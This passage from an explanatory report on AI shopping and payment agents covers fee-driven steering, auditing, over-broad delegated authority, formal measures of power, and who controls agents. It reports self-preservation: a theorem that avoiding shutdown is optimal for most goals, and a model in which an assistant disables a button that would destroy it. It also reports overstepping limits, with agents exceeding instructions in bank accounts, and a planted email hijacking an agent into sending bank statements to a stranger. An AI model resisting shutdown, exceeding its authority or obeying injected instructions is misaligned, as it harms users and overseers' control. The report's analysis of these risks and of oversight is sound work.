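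Small distortions take many runs to detect. If a fee shifts an even choice between two shops by five percentage points, detecting it would take roughly 1,600 runs with the fee and 1,600 without, by the usual statistical standards. An auditor can easily do this with test agents that stop before paying, but a user who buys a few things a month cannot.

The auditor would need the provider's cooperation, since an outsider can't switch off Meta's fees. The auditor would also have to examine the whole conversation. In Jiapeng Li's test, a model used as a judge rated all 20 of the steered recommendations it checked as consistent with the shopper's answers. Only a separate check showed that the questions were one-sided. The provider's instructions to its agent might also show no sign of steering if it had trained the model to prefer sales that earn a fee.

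As a less intrusive step, Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or outside evaluators publish how strongly each agent responds to position, price and labels. Users could then compare agents, but the results would need updating with every model. In their tests, one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

### Whether disclosure and competition are enough

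Opponents of a new duty can argue that users already have a remedy in switching assistants. If Muse's fees led it to overcharge people, OpenAI could advertise that it takes no cut, and reviewers could publish price comparisons. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a related solution in which merchants that want to promote their goods use separate agents that openly work for them, since a general assistant has no reason to favor one merchant's revenue.

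That division of roles is sensible, but it depends on the assistant's provider having no financial interest in the sale, and Meta's plan would give Meta one. Competition also works best when customers can tell they are getting a bad deal, and the employees in Anthropic's market mostly couldn't. A user who did notice might still hesitate to leave an agent that had spent months learning about their family, diet and travel plans.

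A disclosure such as "Meta may earn a fee from this purchase" doesn't tell the user whether a cheaper offer existed. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) warns that an answer can be accurate and balanced and still steer the user toward options that earn the provider money. A more useful notice would show the agent's chosen offer next to the best one it found from a shop that pays no fee.

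A broad duty to serve the user's best interest would be expensive to enforce, because people could keep disputing whether a hotel or a suitcase was best for someone. A narrower rule would be easier to check. It could bar merchant payments from affecting an agent's choices, require the provider to show the fee before the user approves, and give an auditor the access needed to run paired tests. Meta could still charge merchants the fees that are meant to keep Muse free. If it had to rely on subscriptions instead, more people might end up with a weaker model, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that they would get worse deals as a result.

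## How much power the agents held, and whose it was

Most of the agents in these cases held more authority than their tasks needed. The table compares the authority each agent held with what its task needed, as of early December 2026 or, for the older cases, at the time.

| Task | Authority needed | Authority held | Who could see the limits | Who could revoke it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
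| Claim the television refund through Gmail | Read one receipt, send one message | Read all mail, write to anyone | Google saw the scope, and only OpenAI saw its own approval rules | The user, in a few clicks at Google |
| Suggest emails to delete (Summer Yue) | Read mail | Delete mail | Nobody outside the chat | The user, who had to run to her computer |
| Check the rent with a bank password | Read one transaction | Almost anything the customer can do | The provider, if anyone | The user, by changing the password |
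| Check the rent through Plaid | Read one transaction | Read all linked accounts | The bank, Plaid and OpenAI | The user, by disconnecting, though OpenAI has 30 days to delete its copy |
| Buy $80 shoes with ChatGPT Wallet | One payment | One approved payment | The user, OpenAI and the card network | The user, by declining, but only before payment |
| Buy a $30 dog toy with Robinhood's card, approval off | One payment | The whole monthly limit | The user, the agent and Robinhood | The user, by deleting the card in the app |
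| Buy headphones under an AP2 mandate | One purchase from either of two shops | The same, in any color and possibly twice | The merchant and the credential provider, each in part | The provider, if asked, or else the expiry date |
| Order printer paper with Comet | One order | The whole signed-in Amazon account | The user and Perplexity | The user, by signing out; Amazon's block reportedly lasted less than a day |

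An agent holds the most power beyond what its task needs when a password or broad token opens a whole account, and the least when each payment needs its own token. People who delegate to other people have the same problem. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) quotes the law professor Tamar Frankel's observation that someone with delegated power can use it for purposes other than the one they received it for.

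Agents that hold more authority than they need don't necessarily misuse it. Mills reported that agents had exceeded their instructions inside bank accounts, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

The last column matters most when something goes wrong, because revocation helps only if it takes effect before the agent acts. Kolt also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to step in, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

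### Counting an agent's options

Researchers have proposed several ways to put a number on power. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced one called empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that it combines how much an agent can influence its surroundings with how much of that influence it can perceive. Formally, it is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions *A* can carry to its later sensor readings *S*:

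empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*).

The mutual information I(*A*; *S*) measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. Empowerment is the largest value it can take across all possible choices of *p*(*a*), the probability of choosing each action. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results.

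Suppose one agent may either wire $50,000 to a particular account or do nothing. It has two possible outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Another agent may buy one of 1,023 $10 books or nothing. It has 1,024 possible outcomes, so its empowerment is 10 bits. A developer who penalized empowerment alone would restrict the book buyer first, even though that agent can lose its user only $10.

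The number also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If the first agent could wire any whole number of cents up to $50,000, it would have about 22 bits, but the most its user could lose would stay the same.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a different measure, which they call POWER. It starts from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function *R*, which gives every state of the world a score, and they average over many possible goals:

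POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*) is the highest total score an agent with goal *R* could collect starting from state *s*. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the score of the starting state, which the agent did not choose. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

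For a single choice among *N* lasting outcomes, POWER is the average score of the best one. If the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is *N*/(*N* + 1). POWER is therefore 2/3 for the wire agent and 1,024/1,025 for the book buyer. When every outcome has the same range of scores, POWER ranks the two agents in the same order as empowerment does.

### Adding the stakes

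POWER can reflect stakes because it depends on which goals go into the average. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0, while each payment's score can be anywhere from minus its price to plus its price. The wire would then be the better choice for half of all goals, with an average score of 25,000, and doing nothing would be better for the other half. The wire agent's POWER is therefore 12,500. An agent choosing among 1,023 books has a POWER of about 10, because for almost every goal at least one book scores close to 10.

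| Measure | $50,000 wire or nothing | One of 1,023 books or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| POWER, all outcomes on the same scale | 0.667 | 0.999 |
| POWER, payments scaled by price | 12,500 | About 10 |
| Most the user can lose | $50,000 | $10 |

Scaling by price reverses the ranking, but many of the stakes have no price. For example, a dot that turns down a radio show in Casey Newton's name spends nothing. A useful measure would need an estimated loss for every outcome, including disclosures, contracts and damage to the user's reputation. It would also have to count the other accounts that can be reached through a mailbox.

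The measure should also cover a long enough period. An agent that starts a free trial looks harmless if the measure covers only the first day. Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment for requiring an arbitrary choice of how many steps to count.

Finally, the measure should subtract whatever the user can undo. If an action *a* causes a loss *L*(*a*) and the user can recover a share *r*(*a*) of it, the agent's worst case is the largest value of *L*(*a*) × (1 − *r*(*a*)). A $600 flight booking then counts as $0 if the user notices in time and can cancel it for free, and as $600 if not. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recommends building rollbacks, which void or reverse an agent's actions. By this measure, a working rollback reduces the agent's power without removing any of its options.

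### Measuring the user's power

Another approach is to measure how much power the user has while the agent is working. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as, roughly, the number of goals the person could attain. If *C* is the chance of attaining a goal when the person pursues it, with a discount for delay, then

power = log₂ of the sum of *C*² over all the possible goals.

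Squaring the probability of reaching each goal gives more weight to goals a person can reliably reach. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals they choose has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the base-2 logarithm of 1 is 0. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) favors certain outcomes over coin tosses to give an AI system an incentive to reduce uncertainty.

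Suppose a user has eight possible errands and a 50% chance of completing each one alone. The squared chances add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2, and the base-2 logarithm of that sum gives the user 1 bit of power. With an assistant that succeeds 90% of the time, the sum is 8 × 0.81 = 6.48 and the user has 2.7 bits. If the assistant then loses the user's savings and five of the errands become unaffordable, the user is down to 1.3 bits. Mistakenly buying a $10 book would probably leave all eight possible. Large losses therefore lower the score without anyone assigning a value to each outcome, though somebody still has to list the user's possible goals and estimate the chances.

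Information-theoretic empowerment is a poor measure of a user's power over an assistant because it counts choices that don't affect the user's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three turns in which to act. In one version, the person can flip any of seven switches that affect none of the goals, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. In the other, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the four goals, which gives only 3.7 bits. Similarly, a settings page full of choices about an assistant's tone of voice would raise the user's empowerment without helping the user stop a purchase.

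They also show that a clear record is not evidence of good service. In their example with two goals, a system that delivers the requested outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails lets an observer learn 0.9 bits about what the person wanted. If the system always swaps the two outcomes, the observer learns just as much, but the person never gets what they asked for. A provider's logs would have to show whether the agent fulfilled the request, not merely that the agent's actions depended on the request.

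Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system should aim to increase human power, which would sometimes lead it to ask for confirmation. In their example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the system waits for the order and one confirmation before it acts. A system that maximized the person's empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for human mistakes.

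However, making this measure an assistant's goal has side effects. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system might inadvertently gain more power than the person it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. In their model, the system usually lets people pause it but tends to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. That is worrying in an assistant whose user may want to disconnect it for good. The measure seems safer as a check on an assistant than as its goal, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

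### Three answers to whose power it is

These numbers do not establish who holds the power. One answer is that the user does, because the agent's authority comes from the user, who can revoke it. Under agency law, a principal can likewise end the relationship with a human agent by revoking the agent's authority.

The power could instead belong to the agent, which chooses each action and can use everything the credential allows. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The user does not specify which website to use, what to sell or how to find customers, so the agent has to decide. A better model can also do more with the same token. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that knows how to reach only three of five possible end states. If scores are evenly spread, its POWER is 3/4 and rises to 5/6 once it learns to reach the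 other two, although its permissions have not changed.

The third candidate is the provider, because one company's model acts for millions of people at once. Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent instance, which has one user's history, memory and tools, from the model it runs on. The provider chooses, and can replace, the model that all the instances share.

### A revoked token

When a user removes ChatGPT on Google's permissions page, the dot can no longer open the mailbox. This is strong evidence that the access belongs to the user and the dot only borrows it, since the dot can lose it at any moment and cannot restore it.

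But revocation can leave behind a forwarding rule or old emails, like those Instinct kept. An agent with a browser and a saved password might also get back in through the website.

Theory gives some reason to expect more capable agents to resist being cut off. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, avoiding shutdown and keeping options open is optimal for most goals. They caution that trained systems are rarely optimal, so the theorem does not predict what a dot will do. Still, it suggests that the mail host or the card network should hold the power to revoke access, since either can do so without the agent's cooperation.

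The service can also cut off the agent, as Amazon and several banks have done, so the power is not entirely the user's. When one user revokes access, the provider loses little power because it still acts for everyone else.

### A hijacked agent

If a planted email makes a dot send the user's bank statements to a stranger, the dot is using a valid token that the user granted and could revoke. The user's claim still correctly describes where the authority came from, but it is little help in practice because the user does not know there is anything to revoke.

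The agent has a weaker claim to the power. The model still selects each action, but its actions now serve the attacker. By Turner and colleagues' definition of power as the ability to achieve one's goals, the attacker holds it, within the limits of the credential. Attributing the power to the agent would also achieve little because, as Kolt points out, fines, prison and loss of reputation do not deter software that has no stake in them.

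The provider is best placed to prevent the next theft, though it did not choose this one either. Chan and colleagues suggest an oversight layer that detects suspicious actions, such as draining a bank account, and lets a person or another system reject them. They also suggest giving each agent instance an ID. An OAuth token works at only one service, so the bank cannot use it to tell that the agent misbehaving there is the one that behaved strangely at a shop an hour earlier. With a shared ID, the bank could suspend that instance without locking out the customer.

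Agent IDs would be useful only if they were widely recognized, while a provider can add an oversight layer on its own. An ID could also help attackers find the agents of wealthy users. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that let investigators trace an agent's action back to a person. If an agent were hijacked, that trail would lead to the victim, so it would also need to include the message that misled the agent.

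### A faulty update that reaches every user

A provider could release a new model that sometimes buys a $10 book nobody wanted. No user would have chosen the update, and each could revoke only their own agent's access. One agent's mistake would be almost harmless, but the same mistake by 5,000 agents would cost as much as the $50,000 wire. One unwanted book for each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users would cost $25 million.

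Unlike ordinary errors, these mistakes happen together. If a million agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of wasting $10 in a given month, and they err independently, about 1,000 users lose a total of $10,000, and the total is rarely far from that. If a single fault makes all the agents err at once, users lose nothing in 999 months out of 1,000 and $10 million in the remaining month. The average loss is the same in both cases, so a measure based on averages would not show the difference.

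Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which warns that one unusual input can make them all fail and that their agreement can then be mistaken for reliability. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) offers some experimental support. When neither people nor language models had a reason to agree or disagree, the models' choices were much more alike than people's. The models were also much worse than people at choosing differently from one another when that was the aim. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that even agents from different companies may converge on the same strategy if their models and training data are similar, so spreading users across providers might help less than hoped.

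Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried about using the same algorithm for all decisions of one kind. They reject a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single crop risks losing the whole harvest, and doubt that a shared algorithm makes the same people more likely to be excluded everywhere. But their argument is mainly about fairness, and a fault that causes agents to spend money is closer to the crop failure. One clear advantage of a shared model here is that the provider can repair every agent at once.

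The provider can change every agent at once, which is the best reason to say the power belongs to the provider. It could deliberately use that ability, for example to favor shops that pay a fee, without exceeding any user's spending limit. Users still decide how much authority their own agents have, but none of them can see or limit the combined authority of all the agents.

Limits on that total would therefore have to apply to the provider. OpenAI says in its announcement of ChatGPT Wallet that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. It opened the wallet only to US Pro subscribers at first, to learn from them. Providers could also start with a small group when they release a new model that will use permissions people have already granted. If Meta gave the faulty update to 1% of daily users and watched their purchases for a week, and the agent bought each of them one unwanted book, the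 books would cost $250,000 instead of $25 million.

Shops and banks could protect themselves as well. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which a service could close during an incident while people kept using the site. If an agent's credential also included its model version, a shop could refuse agents running a faulty version and keep serving other agents.
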